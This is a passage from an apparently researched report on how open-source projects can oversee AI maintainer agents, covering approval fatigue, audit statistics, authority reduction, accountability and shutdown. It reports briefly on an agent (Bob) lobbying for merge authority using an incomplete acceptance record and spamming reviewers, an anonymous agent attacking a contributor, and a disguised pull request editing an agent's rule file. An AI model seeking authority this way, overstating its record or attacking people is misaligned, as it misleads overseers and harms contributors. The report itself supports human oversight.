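Developers who review an agent's code carefully can still approve its actions with little scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or reading a file, without close review. Such actions can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code the developer later checks.

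Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved without close review more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users of agents hear about more incidents and also face more prompts. The survey relied on self-reports and didn't aim for a representative sample, so the 61% can't be generalized to all developers. A quick approval can also be reasonable inside a well-configured sandbox. But the result suggests that warning Larkspur's volunteers about the dangers won't be enough to get them to read the prompts closely.

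The number of prompts is one reason users review an agent's actions poorly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* studied 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without prompts, a risk some users accept because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of them in a session. In 31 cases, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action.

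A long run of approvals is poor evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that it may reflect habit, fatigue or the pressure to keep moving. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research showing that people tend to accept a consent box by habit if it looks like familiar boilerplate. If every Larkspur request opens with the same three sentences, the volunteers will soon skip them. The first line of each request should describe what is unusual about it.

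Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires as requests pile up. In the simulation, escalating every action let more dangerous actions through than escalating about two thirds. The result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it illustrates the argument but doesn't test it on people.

Even when maintainers aren't tired, they can still make mistakes by trusting the agent's recommendation over their own reading, a habit called automation bias. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably.

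If a volunteer can approve a request with one key but must write a paragraph to refuse it, the form favours approval. Refusing should take no more work than approving, and the volunteer can add the reason later. For reserved decisions, the project could make approval take slightly longer, for example by asking the volunteer to name the file or user group that the action affects.

### When requests outrun reviewers

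Agents can help a project a great deal if people keep up with them. *Repo Assist* (Syme, 2026) describes a GitHub agent that labels issues, answers questions and proposes fixes, while the maintainer keeps control by reviewing its pull requests. Syme's *The Impact of Automated Repository Maintenance Assistance* reports that 13 repositories closed 578 issues with its help. The median project closed issues eight times as fast as before and merged pull requests ten times as fast. According to the study, the most important factor was the rate at which human maintainers decided to act.

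The large multiples call for some caution because they come from GitHub's own researchers and many of the projects had been nearly dormant. For example, a project that goes from closing one issue every two months to closing four a month has sped up eightfold. The finding about human decisions is easier to believe, because an agent that must ask can't finish more work than people approve. If it sends ten requests a week and the volunteers decide on six, about 200 will be waiting after a year, however good the agent's work is.

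Faster decisions aren't always better, though. A volunteer could raise Larkspur's decision rate by approving the whole queue in an evening. A project should track the rate together with a measure of how carefully its reviewers work, such as the share of planted faults they catch.

Requiring approval less often can reduce the load. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's report that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. This works only if the sandbox is set up correctly, and it can't replace approval of a merge, which affects users outside the sandbox. Some systems ask a person to approve a whole plan instead of each step. That suits a long repair that ends in a draft, because a maintainer still sees the finished code before it is merged.

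A higher escalation threshold also reduces requests, but it lets the agent take bigger risks without asking. Larkspur should raise it only for classes of action where reviews have achieved little. Fifty approvals in a row don't prove this, since the volunteers may have given them by reflex. The volunteers should first reread a sample closely. He and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review, and to monitor which code people no longer read. Otherwise, busy reviewers make that choice themselves whenever they approve code without reading it.

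The project can also have the agent produce less. In dotnet/runtime, the core of Microsoft's .NET programming platform, GitHub's coding agent can open a pull request only after a maintainer asks for one. From May 2025 to March 2026, the agent opened 878, about 14% of the total. Maintainers merged 535 and closed 253 without merging them, so roughly a third of the decided pull requests were not used even though a maintainer had requested every one. Of the decided pull requests from Microsoft's own staff, 87% were merged.

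Limiting the agent's output is probably the best first step for a small project, because each finished draft adds to what maintainers have to review. According to CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kyverno, outside contributors once sent the project 20 pull requests in 15 minutes, and one maintainer found the number alone discouraging. Larkspur could have its agent stop drafting optional changes whenever ten requests are waiting. That limit shouldn't apply to security alerts.

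More reviewers would help most, but they are hard to find. The company that He and colleagues studied increased its number of reviewers by half and still fell behind. At Larkspur, the same increase would mean finding one or two more volunteers, who would need months to learn the code and would take up the other reviewers' time.

Maintainers could also use AI to help with reviewing. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time. A survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that developers who had adopted AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume. Teams with the heaviest load may be the most likely to adopt it, which would hide some of the benefit. Still, neither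 result suggests that a small project can clear its backlog with AI review.

AI summaries can also pass on the agent's mistakes. In a scenario from *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), an agent links a pull request to the wrong issue, and the author accepts the link without checking. A second agent then writes a summary based on that issue, and a third picks a reviewer with the wrong expertise. The paper presents this as a risk in the design it proposes and doesn't measure how often it occurs.

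Larkspur could make the same mistake with the newcomer's pull request titled "Fix spelling in the user guide", which also edited the rule file. If the agent's summary repeated that title, the volunteers would get a stranger's false claim from their own agent. The program should take the list of changed files from GitHub and put it above any model-written text, so that volunteers first see that the pull request changes the agent's rules.

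## When should an agent's authority grow or shrink?

Maintainers will want to stop answering requests about work the agent nearly always gets right. They should do this one class of work at a time, after checking enough of the agent's decisions in that class to show that its error rate is below the escalation threshold. A small project may need years to collect that many decisions.

### Bob's acceptance rate

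Bob, the agent that merges some of its own pull requests, argues that trust is earned. To justify its new authority in March 2026, Bob cited more than 1,700 sessions and a 98.6% acceptance rate for its pull requests. It compared itself to an engineer who needs approval for everything at first and for less as they gain experience.

Projects do promote people this way. But an acceptance rate counts only what Erik agreed to merge, and he had a backlog of Bob's pull requests. It leaves out faults that appeared after the merge and lumps all of Bob's work together. Bob also had little experience of merging alone. According to Bob, the first merge to go through its complete process came on 16 March, six days after the post that claimed no bad merges.

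A good record can also make an agent's later changes more likely to be accepted, which improves the record further. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 changes that coding agents had proposed to make software faster. Maintainers accepted 31–37% of changes from agents with weak records in the repository and 70% from agents with the strongest records. Acceptance showed no similar link to the tests or measurements that came with a change. The researchers then ran 30 merged changes themselves. Eighteen delivered the promised gain, three delivered less, and nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the software behaved on inputs that the tests didn't cover. An acceptance rate can therefore count many faulty changes as successes, though these rates may not hold for other merges because the sample included only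 changes that edited a test.

### Magpie's conditions for automatic merging

Under Apache Magpie's *Design Principles*, agents start with suggestions, then move on to drafts, other visible changes and finally a few reversible kinds of merge. Each step needs evidence that the project is healthier for the people in it, and speed doesn't count as evidence. Agents never gain the authority to send outgoing messages, however good their record.

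Before a project using Apache Magpie turns on automatic merging, it must work with human confirmation for two release cycles and pass a check of four signals. Magpie's *Contributor-sentiment evaluation methodology* compares each signal with its level over an equally long period before the project adopted Magpie.

| Signal | What Magpie measures | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | The share of maintainers' first replies to newcomers that are dismissive | No increase |
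| Time to first reply | The median wait for a reply from a maintainer, ignoring bots | At most 50% longer |
| Retention | The share of newcomers who open a second pull request within 180 days of the first one closing | At most 10 percentage points lower |
| Reviewer load | How unevenly reviews fall on maintainers, on a scale from 0 (even) to 1 (one person does them all) | An increase of at most 0.10 |

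A project must meet all four conditions over two release cycles or six months, whichever is longer. A maintainer then reads the results and decides, because Apache Magpie treats the figures as a reason to look closer, not as proof of health or harm.

The check can catch damage that a count of merges would miss, such as newcomers leaving because nobody talks to them any more. But the figures will be noisy in a small project. If Larkspur has ten newcomers in each period, losing one lowers retention by 10 percentage points. The complete figure also takes about a year, because a newcomer whose pull request closes in the sixth month has another 180 days to send a second one.

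None of the four signals measures whether the agent's merges are correct. Contributors could be happy while the agent merges faults that users will find later, so a project also needs evidence about errors. No one has tried the conditions in practice either, because Apache Magpie has built no tools for automatic merging.

### What a clean record proves

Doctors face the same problem when a new operation has had no complications so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons that if nothing has gone wrong in n cases, where n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n.

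The rule comes from finding the failure rate above which a clean record would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. If each case fails with probability p, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)^n, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. For example, if 2% of merges were faulty, 150 clean merges in a row would happen only about 5% of the time, so a record of 150 clean merges supports the claim that the failure rate is below 2%.

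It takes about 1,500 clean changes to show that the agent is below Larkspur's 0.2% threshold for parser changes. The table applies the same reasoning to two other kinds of change, with invented monthly numbers. The middle row assumes that a bad update takes up 40 hours.

| Change | Threshold | Clean cases needed | Cases per month | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a sentence in the documentation | About 83% | 2 | 30 | A few days |
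| Updating a dependency | About 1% | About 290 | 20 | Over a year |
| Changing the parser | About 0.2% | About 1,500 | 5 | 25 years |

The documentation row uses the exact formula because 3/n doesn't work for so few cases. Two good corrections are enough only because a bad one does little harm.

With a single failure in n cases, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the parser would need about 2,400 cases to meet the target. The volunteers should also choose the starting date in advance. If they restart the count after every failure, almost any agent will eventually produce a long clean run.

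Meta can gather evidence much faster. It judges each runbook, a preset prompt for one kind of code change, on its own record. According to Adams and colleagues, a runbook qualifies for automatic merging only if it has caused no production incidents in the past 60 days, has low rates of reverts and human rejections, and has reached a minimum number of merged changes. A runbook that produces 25 changes a day reaches 1,500 in those 60 days. If two runbooks make identical changes but one has a history of reverts, Meta blocks only that one.

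A small project can't match that volume, but it can reduce the harm a mistake would do. Suppose Larkspur released parser changes in a preview version first, where a fault would take up 20 hours instead of 200. The threshold would rise to about 2%, and 150 clean changes would be enough. At five a month, that would take two and a half years. The volunteers would still have to review the accumulated changes before releasing them to everyone. Developers seem to want this kind of protection as well as a good record. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would lead them to give agents more autonomy, 66% of responses mentioned reliability, and 59% mentioned limits on the agent, a way to see what it does, or a way to undo its actions.

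### Three assumptions behind the numbers

The 3/n rule assumes that people notice failures. If Larkspur's volunteers hear about only half the faulty merges, 150 apparently clean merges support a failure rate below 4%, not 2%. Parser faults can go unnoticed until somebody loads an unusual file. Documentation errors may last longer, because readers who follow a wrong instruction often blame themselves. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (2026) studied 1,997 pull requests that changed documentation, 1,478 of them by agents. In 34.5% of cases, people deleted nothing from a file after an agent added to it, which could mean that the text was good or that nobody checked it.

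The cases also have to be alike. The rule requires independent events with a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* explains, but agents do better at some kinds of work than others. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that projects merged 82.1% of agents' documentation changes, 66.1% of their new features and 55.4% of their performance improvements. Reviewers may be less strict about documentation, which is another reason not to apply its record to other work. If 140 of Larkspur's 150 clean merges were wording fixes and ten were parser changes, only those ten are evidence about the parser, and they are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

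Rewarding an agent for its total number of merges would also encourage it to produce trivial ones. Erik called a similar risk the "ants" problem, in which Bob would produce many small pull requests instead of a single valuable one. A record built on honest contributions is no evidence of how the agent will handle an attack.

Finally, the agent must stay the same. A new model can be better overall and still misjudge something that the old one handled well. *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) cites evidence that changing the model version can make an agent's behaviour worse. A revised prompt can change what the agent regards as routine, and a new tool for reading web pages exposes it to text from more strangers. Bob can also change less obviously, because it may merge its own "lessons", the notes that guide its behaviour. Each merge slightly changes the agent whose record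 Erik is relying on.

A project should therefore keep the same model version where the supplier allows it, and have the agent go back to asking first when the model, prompt or tools change. The volunteers can still use what they have learned by running the new version on old pull requests whose outcome they know, with the later comments and the final decision hidden. But the new model may have seen Larkspur's public history in training, so a good result on old cases should lead to a short trial on new ones before the agent gets its authority back.

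### Trial runs and random audits

In a trial run, the agent records what it would do and a human volunteer decides as before. The volunteer shouldn't see the agent's answer before deciding, because it might influence her.

Suppose 60 dependency updates arrive at Larkspur over three months. The agent records that it would merge 45 and ask about 15. The volunteers merge 44 of the 45 but refuse one because the library's new publisher has no history. If they were right, the agent should have asked about that update, and with one failure in 45, its true error rate could be up to about 10%. The volunteers merge 12 of the other 15 without hesitation, so the agent didn't need to ask about most of them. The trial measures both kinds of error before the agent can do any harm. But it can't detect mistakes that the agent and the volunteers share, so somebody should check later whether the merged updates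 caused trouble.

Projects that use Magpie already have some of what they need for a trial. According to Apache Magpie, one of its experimental tools looks for small, low-risk pull requests, such as documentation or test changes, and gives the maintainer the exact command to merge each one. A project could test this tool by having a second maintainer decide which pull requests to merge without seeing the tool's list. Magpie's log records every change that a maintainer confirmed and the agent applied, but the project would also need to record refused proposals, since the agent may have got those wrong.

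Once the agent acts alone, the project needs to audit a random sample of the decisions the agent didn't escalate, to find any it should have. Reviewing escalated decisions shows only whether the agent asks too often.

Suppose Larkspur's agent handles 600 items alone in six months. A program, not the agent, picks 60 at random, and the volunteers decide each one afresh. At ten minutes each, this takes ten hours. If they find no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 3/60, or 5%, which still allows up to about 30 wrong decisions among the 600. If the volunteers catch only 60% of the mistakes in the sample, the limit rises to about 8%, or 50 decisions.

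An error rate of 5% is acceptable for labels and wording fixes but much too high for dependency updates. A random sample may also contain only a few dependency updates, so the volunteers should draw a separate sample from each class. Even if they checked all 120 updates from those six months and found no mistakes, they could only conclude that the error rate was below 2.5%.

### Reasons to reduce authority

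Two maintainers should have to approve any increase in the agent's authority, as with other changes to its permissions. Any one maintainer should be able to order a reduction, and a program should make one automatically when certain events occur.

| Trigger | Immediate response | When to restore the authority |
|---|---|---|
| A maintainer reverts one of the agent's merges | The agent asks first about that class of change | When a maintainer finds that the agent wasn't at fault, or after a new trial |
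| Someone discovers a missed escalation | The agent asks first about that class, and volunteers check similar past decisions | After two maintainers correct the rule and a trial goes well |
| The agent is suddenly far more active than usual | All its actions stop | After someone finds the cause and it runs normally for a week |
| A maintainer leaves or joins | The agent asks first about the classes that person used to check | When the current maintainers agree to renew the permission |
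| The model, prompt or tools change | The agent asks first about all merges | After tests on old cases and a short trial |

A revert isn't always the agent's fault, since maintainers also revert good changes when their plans change. Until the reason is clear, requiring the agent to ask first is a small burden if it applies to only one class of change. According to Adams and colleagues, Meta can pause automation for a use that causes an incident, and it permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused one.

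A burst of activity should stop everything, as Bob's case shows. About a week after gaining merge authority, Bob posted more than 45 comments in six hours asking an AI reviewer to look at four pull requests, including 34 on one of them. Bob (2026) writes in *How I Debugged My Own Spam* that Erik noticed before it did. When a GitHub query for earlier requests failed, Bob's script proceeded as if there were none and posted another. Bob corrected this, but four hours later it posted eight more comments on a different pull request because two sessions had checked at the same time. Removing all the causes took six fixes, so Larkspur shouldn't restore an agent's authority just because someone has deployed a fix. A daily limit on comments would have stopped the first burst early.

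A change of maintainers matters because an agent's permission depended on particular people. If the volunteer who understood Larkspur's date tests leaves, the agent may work as before, but nobody will recognise its mistakes. If every permission had an expiry date, the remaining volunteers would have to reconsider it even if they forgot to tell the program that someone had left.

Several recent designs include automatic reductions in an agent's authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that an agent should keep its access rights only while it meets set measures of trust. *Soei* (2026) would grant autonomy separately for each class of task and withdraw it if results got worse, for example after a model upgrade. Larsen and Moghaddam also block agents from writing to the fields that store their own level of authority.

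Other designs also let the software loosen the limits. *Hedwig* (Shukla, 2026) presents a coding agent that learns from a developer's decisions when to ask less often and when to ask more. This might suit one person working on their own code. In a shared project, a tired volunteer may approve requests out of habit, and an agent that learned from those approvals could mistake them for trust and ask even less often.

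### Grazier's objection to sampling

Grazier, who develops Whelk alone, rejects any gradual reduction in checking. His agents may not suggest that he verify less of their work: "No sampling, no tiers, no class of work that ships on tests alone." He thinks a long queue means the pieces of work were too large. He therefore works on one branch at a time, keeps each change under 1,500 hand-written lines, and expects to merge it the day it opens. This makes him the bottleneck, which he considers right for software that people trust with private data.

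His rule doesn't rely on the assumptions behind a clean record, because past cases never exempt a new one from review. It does depend on him continuing to read carefully. Whelk averaged about 22 commits a day, though a single merge can contain several commits. He also decides how much work his agents start, whereas an open-source project has no control over how many pull requests strangers send.

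The ban on suggestions is worth taking seriously even for a project that allows sampling. Erik granted Bob's request for merge authority with a single word. An agent that can ask at any time may eventually ask a maintainer who is too busy to think about the answer. Larkspur could consider its agent's proposals for looser rules only twice a year, using figures the program collected.

Reviewing every change would make sense for Larkspur's parser. Its five changes a month take about an hour and a quarter to review, and the alternative is to collect evidence for 25 years. Reviewing every wording fix would waste the volunteers' time. Thirty fixes a month would take seven and a half hours to review, and if 5% were wrong and the volunteers caught 60% of the errors, the reviews would prevent less than half an hour of harm.

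## Who is responsible, and how can humans step in?

People have to answer for what an AI maintainer does, because it can't make a binding promise or pay for damage. Manita and Amari (2026), in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, point out that agents have no legal standing to give warranties and no liability that anyone could insure. Most open-source licences disclaim warranties, so a user who loses data to a faulty merge will rarely get compensation. But users can reasonably expect a person to explain what happened, repair the damage and change the rule that allowed it.

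### Certifying where code came from

A project needs to know that it may lawfully distribute the code it accepts. Many projects rely on the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short text that contributors agree to by adding a "Signed-off-by" line. Linux kernel maintainers introduced it to document the chain of people who submitted each change, after SCO Group claimed in lawsuits in the early 2000s that the kernel contained its code without permission.

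According to the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)*, people who add the line certify that at least one of these statements is true:

- they created the contribution, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence;
- it is based on earlier work that, to the best of their knowledge, has a licence permitting this;
- they received it from someone who had certified it, and they haven't modified it.

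They also accept that the record, including their personal details, stays public indefinitely. The certificate is a one-way statement, not a contract or a licence. It doesn't cover whether the code works, so a project still needs human approval.

An AI maintainer can break this chain by correcting a contributor's code. Suppose a newcomer signs off a fix for Larkspur, and the agent corrects a bug in it before the merge. The newcomer certified only the original code. A volunteer who passes on the corrected version can't use the third statement, because the agent has modified the code. She has to check the correction and certify it herself. If the agent folded its correction into the newcomer's commit, an automated check would still find the newcomer's sign-off and pass.

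The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line, because only humans can legally certify the origin of code. The person who submits a change must review all the AI-generated code, check that its licence is compatible, sign it off and take full responsibility. An AI assistant that finds a bug may write the fix and the report, but it "must never send anything itself". Under a rule like this, Bob could not merge its own unreviewed changes, but Larkspur's agent could still draft a fix for a volunteer to check, sign and submit.

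Projects disagree about whether to credit the AI. An earlier 2026 version of the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* asked for an "Assisted-by" line on AI-assisted changes. Kernel maintainers agreed to drop the line at a meeting on 8 October, according to Linuxstans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). Only 1,884 of 18,533 changes in one development cycle, about 10%, carried the line, while one maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used language models. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* reports that some contributors didn't know about the requirement and others ignored it. A project can more easily record what its own agent does, because the program that carries out the agent's requests can log each one without relying on anyone to disclose it.

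Kubernetes bans contributors from listing an AI as co-author, letting it co-sign a commit, or adding a line such as "assisted-by". If something breaks, its maintainers want a human who understands why and can fix it. The project also checks that every co-author has completed a contributor licence agreement, a contract about the rights to contributed code. An AI can't complete one, so the check alerts reviewers when a pull request names an AI as co-author, but it can't detect an AI that nobody named. Whelk's history often lists an AI as co-author, which would break the Kubernetes ban.

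Scientific Python, a community of scientific software maintainers, recommends crediting the AI on a separate line but never as a co-author. It agrees with the kernel developers that an AI must not sign off.

The same division applies to review. According to Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026), kernel developers have funding to run several AI models on each proposed change. Scientific Python notes that Fedora lets reviewers use AI for help but not to decide whether to accept a contribution.

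### Who answers for what

Several people and organisations can share responsibility for one bad merge, because each controlled part of what led to it.

| Who | What they control | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| The maintainer who approved the action | The decision on that exact version | Whether they read it and had good reason to accept it |
| The person who runs the agent | Its model, instructions, credentials and schedule | A faulty set-up, excessive access or a failure to stop it |
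| The project or its foundation | The rules on what the agent may do | The choice of rules, warnings to users and repairs |
| The model's supplier | The model and the service that runs it | Defects in either, as far as its contract and the law require |

The supplier doesn't know Larkspur's rules and didn't give the model access to the repository, so the volunteers can't settle a harmed user's complaint by blaming the supplier. They may still have their own complaint against it.

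In a small project, one person may approve changes, run the agent and set the rules. In *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks*, a maintainer on CPAN, the public archive of Perl software, describes using a bot called koan in spring 2026. The bot drafted fixes but couldn't merge them. The maintainer reports reviewing and merging all 575 pull requests personally and accepts responsibility for every line.

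A reader doubted that anyone could properly review about 190 pull requests a week, and pointed to two changes in the XML-Parser module. The maintainer replied that both decisions had been deliberate, and that one had broken other software and needed a quick repair. Users therefore had someone who could explain the decision, but accepting responsibility didn't prevent the fault, and the process had no second reviewer to catch it.

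The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had an anonymous operator, so Shambaugh had nobody to ask to stop it. A project should publish the name of the person who runs its agent, even if that person isn't a maintainer.

### When nobody was asked

No one approves an action that the agent takes alone. If the agent merges the edit that puts the false package name in Larkspur's user guide, the person who wrote the edit is to blame, but the volunteers may never find out who that was. Two volunteers approved the rule that let the edit through, perhaps a year earlier. Unless the project has named someone to deal with such mistakes, each volunteer may assume that another is doing it.

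Each class of action that the agent handles alone should therefore have a named human owner, who

- checks the random samples of the agent's decisions;
- receives complaints about them;
- can stop the agent from acting alone in that class without asking anyone;
- explains mistakes and organises the repair.

Larkspur could name an owner and a deputy beside each "act and record" entry in its rule file. The program would treat any entry without an owner as "ask first".

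The person who owns a class of decisions should answer for the rule and the checks rather than for each decision. Nobody could have read the roughly 4,000 issues that ClawSweeper closed in a day, but an owner could still report the ground for each closure and how many in a sample were wrong, and could reopen the wrongly closed issues. Blaming a volunteer for every error would be unfair, and few people would take the job. If no one is willing to answer for a class of decisions, the project's human maintainers should keep making those decisions themselves.

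### What six organisations' policies leave out

Manita and Amari compared AI-contribution policies at six organisations. They scored each policy from 0 to 5 on six topics. A 0 meant the policy didn't mention the topic, and a 5 meant it had a mandatory, verifiable rule that covered autonomous agents. The table shows the scores for the topics closest to human control, and the total for all six.

| Organisation | Responsibility | Human oversight | Maintainers' workload | Total out of 30 |
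|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM | 4 | 5 | 2 | 20 |
| matplotlib | 4 | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| OpenInfra | 3 | 4 | 0 | 18 |
| SymPy | 2 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Apache Software Foundation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Linux Foundation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

LLVM, which develops tools for building compilers, scored highest on oversight because its contributors must be able to answer reviewers' questions about their work. Manita and Amari add that contributors must do so without going back to the AI. webpack's *AI Usage Policy* uses the same wording as LLVM's policy to make the contributor the author and hold them fully accountable. It also warns that regenerating copyrighted material with AI doesn't remove the copyright.

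A proposal at Debian, a Linux distribution, would make contributors vouch for the technical merit, security, licence compliance and usefulness of what they submit. According to the news site LWN, it would also ban using generative AI with embargoed security reports.

These rules assume a person is behind each contribution. Only LLVM and matplotlib explicitly ban autonomous agents. SymPy, a mathematics library, had just adopted an AI policy when the agent that attacked Shambaugh opened a pull request there too. SymPy's community found that the policy covered people using AI tools but not an agent acting alone. Manita proposed an amendment the next day, but the pull request was closed without being merged, and the issue was still open in May 2026. Because of this involvement, he had a stake in the question when he co-wrote the study.

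The study found other gaps in oversight. No policy required a new risk assessment at review, at the merge or afterwards. None set out a systematic way to undo an agent's actions, although a voluntary US risk framework and a set of standards from the University of California, Berkeley call for one. None limited how much work contributors could send to reviewers.

The scores need careful interpretation. The Apache Software Foundation got 0 for human oversight because its AI guidance deals mainly with licensing, but its separate release policy requires people to test and vote. Manita and Amari say independent researchers should repeat the scoring before anyone treats it as stable. All six policies concern outsiders' contributions, and their gaps could matter more for an AI maintainer, which may act before anyone in the project has checked its work.

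### What EU law adds

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those employers use to choose staff. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interpret its output and intervene. As Manita and Amari note, the Act doesn't define the difference between meaningful oversight and rubber-stamping, so it gives little guidance about a maintainer who approves requests by reflex.

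These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. An agent that sorts bug reports and merges updates for a free library doesn't clearly fit any high-risk category, so Article 14 probably won't apply to Larkspur even then. The volunteers could still check whether each of them can see what the agent is doing, understand why, and stop it.

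The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of software and devices, is more relevant to open-source foundations. It imposes duties on "open-source software stewards", organisations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report actively exploited vulnerabilities in software it helps to develop. Larkspur's three volunteers aren't a steward, because only a legal entity can be one.

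Kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman wrote in September 2026 that updated EU guidance meant "we" had to start reporting only in December 2027. That is one developer's reading, so each foundation should check its own position. A foundation's agent that reads security reports should alert a person at once, because the foundation has the duty to report.

### How to stop the agent and repair the damage

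When an AI maintainer starts doing harm, the humans should usually take these steps in order:

1. Pause the agent. They have to end the current sessions and cancel any that are waiting, because switching off the schedule only prevents new ones.
2. Withdraw its credentials. A paused agent may restart, and a thief who has copied its token doesn't need the agent at all.
3. Revert its harmful actions. If they do this while the agent is still running, it may repeat them.
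4. Notify the people affected.
5. Review the log to find out what happened and what else the agent did.

Some incidents call for a different order. If someone has stolen the agent's token, the volunteers should withdraw it first. If a faulty release is already damaging users' files, one volunteer should warn users while another stops the agent. The volunteers should also copy the log before they delete the machine the agent ran on, since the log may disappear with it.

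Pausing has to cover every copy of the agent. Bob's second burst of comments came from two sessions at once, so stopping one could have left the other running. To withdraw the agent's credentials, the volunteers should replace every key it could read, which may include keys to the chat service, the package registry and the test machines.

Reverting a merge creates a new change that reverses the old one. Later work may depend on the merged code, and reverting a dependency update can bring back a security flaw that the update fixed. The volunteers should test each reversal and have a person approve it. Closures and labels are easier to undo if the log shows which rule caused them. If the agent has wrongly closed 300 bug reports as duplicates, a simple program can reopen everything closed under that rule. Without that log, volunteers have to search by hand, as maintainers did across several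 repositories after the matplotlib and SymPy incidents.

A person should write the notice to users. It should list the affected versions, describe the possible harm, and explain what users should do and when to expect more news. If the agent acted alone, the notice should state this and name the person handling the repair. A notice about a security flaw also needs the security team's approval.

The log should let a volunteer who wasn't there reconstruct each action. Every entry needs

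- the time, the action and the item it affected;
- the exact version of the code;
- the facts that the program checked and the rule it applied;
- the versions of the model and its instructions;
- the account used, and the name of anyone who approved the action.

The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log of its actions, and a person should be able to read it. At Larkspur, the agent takes about 100 actions a month on its own, so a volunteer could read one line for each in a few minutes. A project with thousands of actions a month needs a program to group them by rule and pick out unusual ones. Entries about private security reports should go into a separate log that only the security team can open.

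### What reverting can't undo

Some harm continues after the repository is back to normal.

| What happened | What people can reverse | What remains | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project published a faulty release | They can usually withdraw it from the registry | Copies that users have installed | Publish a corrected version and tell users to update |
| A password or key leaked | They can delete it from the current files | Copies in the project's history and elsewhere | Replace it and look for signs of misuse |
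| The agent sent a message | They can delete or correct a public post | Emails, screenshots and hurt feelings | Have a person correct it and apologise |
| The agent revealed a security flaw | They can hide the comment | Attackers' knowledge of the flaw | Bring the fix and the announcement forward |

The maintainer who used koan published 58 releases in three weeks. One version of IPC-Run, a module for running other programs, produced 103 failure reports from volunteers who test CPAN software on different systems. A corrected version came out five days later and produced no failure reports. The maintainer treats the failures as useful signals because they exposed gaps in the automated checks. They may be, but users who installed the faulty version were finding those gaps for the project. A preview release would have let testers try the version before users did. When a reader suggested this,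 the maintainer objected that the main problems were in other software that depended on the modules. Another reader replied that some volunteers test that software too.

A false "Signed-off-by" line is also hard to remove, because the project's history normally keeps it even after someone reverts the code. The Linux Foundation describes adding a separate certification later for commits that arrived without the line. Once a person has checked the code's origin, Larkspur could do the same and note that the agent's line was invalid.

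Deleting a hostile message doesn't stop people from discussing it. The agent's attack on Shambaugh became a lead story in LWN's *Leading items* (2026). If Larkspur's own agent had written it, the volunteers could delete the post and apologise, but the contributor's name would still be in other people's articles.

### Keeping the power to step in

At least two people should have owner rights, the highest level of access, so that one can act when the other is away. If each is unavailable 10% of the time, independently of the other, both are unavailable 1% of the time. Shared holidays make the real figure higher. A second owner also gives attackers another account to steal, so both accounts need strong login protection.

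These rights have to cover more than the code repository. The koan bot ran on its maintainer's personal account with Anthropic. A colleague with owner rights could have blocked the bot from the repositories, but probably couldn't have switched it off. Cobra's creator had a similar problem when Jules filled his queue while he was on a cruise. Larkspur should keep the agent's account with the AI supplier in the project's name and give two volunteers access.

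The volunteers should practise a shutdown twice a year. Someone who didn't set up the agent should follow the written instructions while another person times them, because an agent can do a lot in a few minutes. If ClawSweeper's 4,000 closures were spread evenly over the day, it would have made about 56 more while a maintainer spent 20 minutes looking for the off switch. The volunteers should check afterwards that each old credential fails. They could also leave the agent off for a week to see whether they can triage reports and publish a release without it.

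Stopping the agent doesn't help much if nobody can repair what it changed. Maintainers can gradually stop understanding code that an agent writes and another program merges, even if every change is good. It is unclear how quickly this happens. Larkspur could adapt LLVM's rule by choosing one of the agent's recent merges every month and asking a volunteer to explain it without AI. If none of the three can, the agent should go back to asking first about that part of the code until somebody has learned it.

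The project also needs new people who know the code. Newcomers often start with simple bugs, which are also the easiest work to give an agent. LLVM doesn't allow AI on the tasks it sets aside for newcomers, and Scientific Python advises contributors not to use AI on such tasks. Larkspur could reserve a few easy fixes each month for people, even though the agent would finish them sooner. Some of those newcomers might later take over from the current volunteers.

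### When the last maintainer leaves

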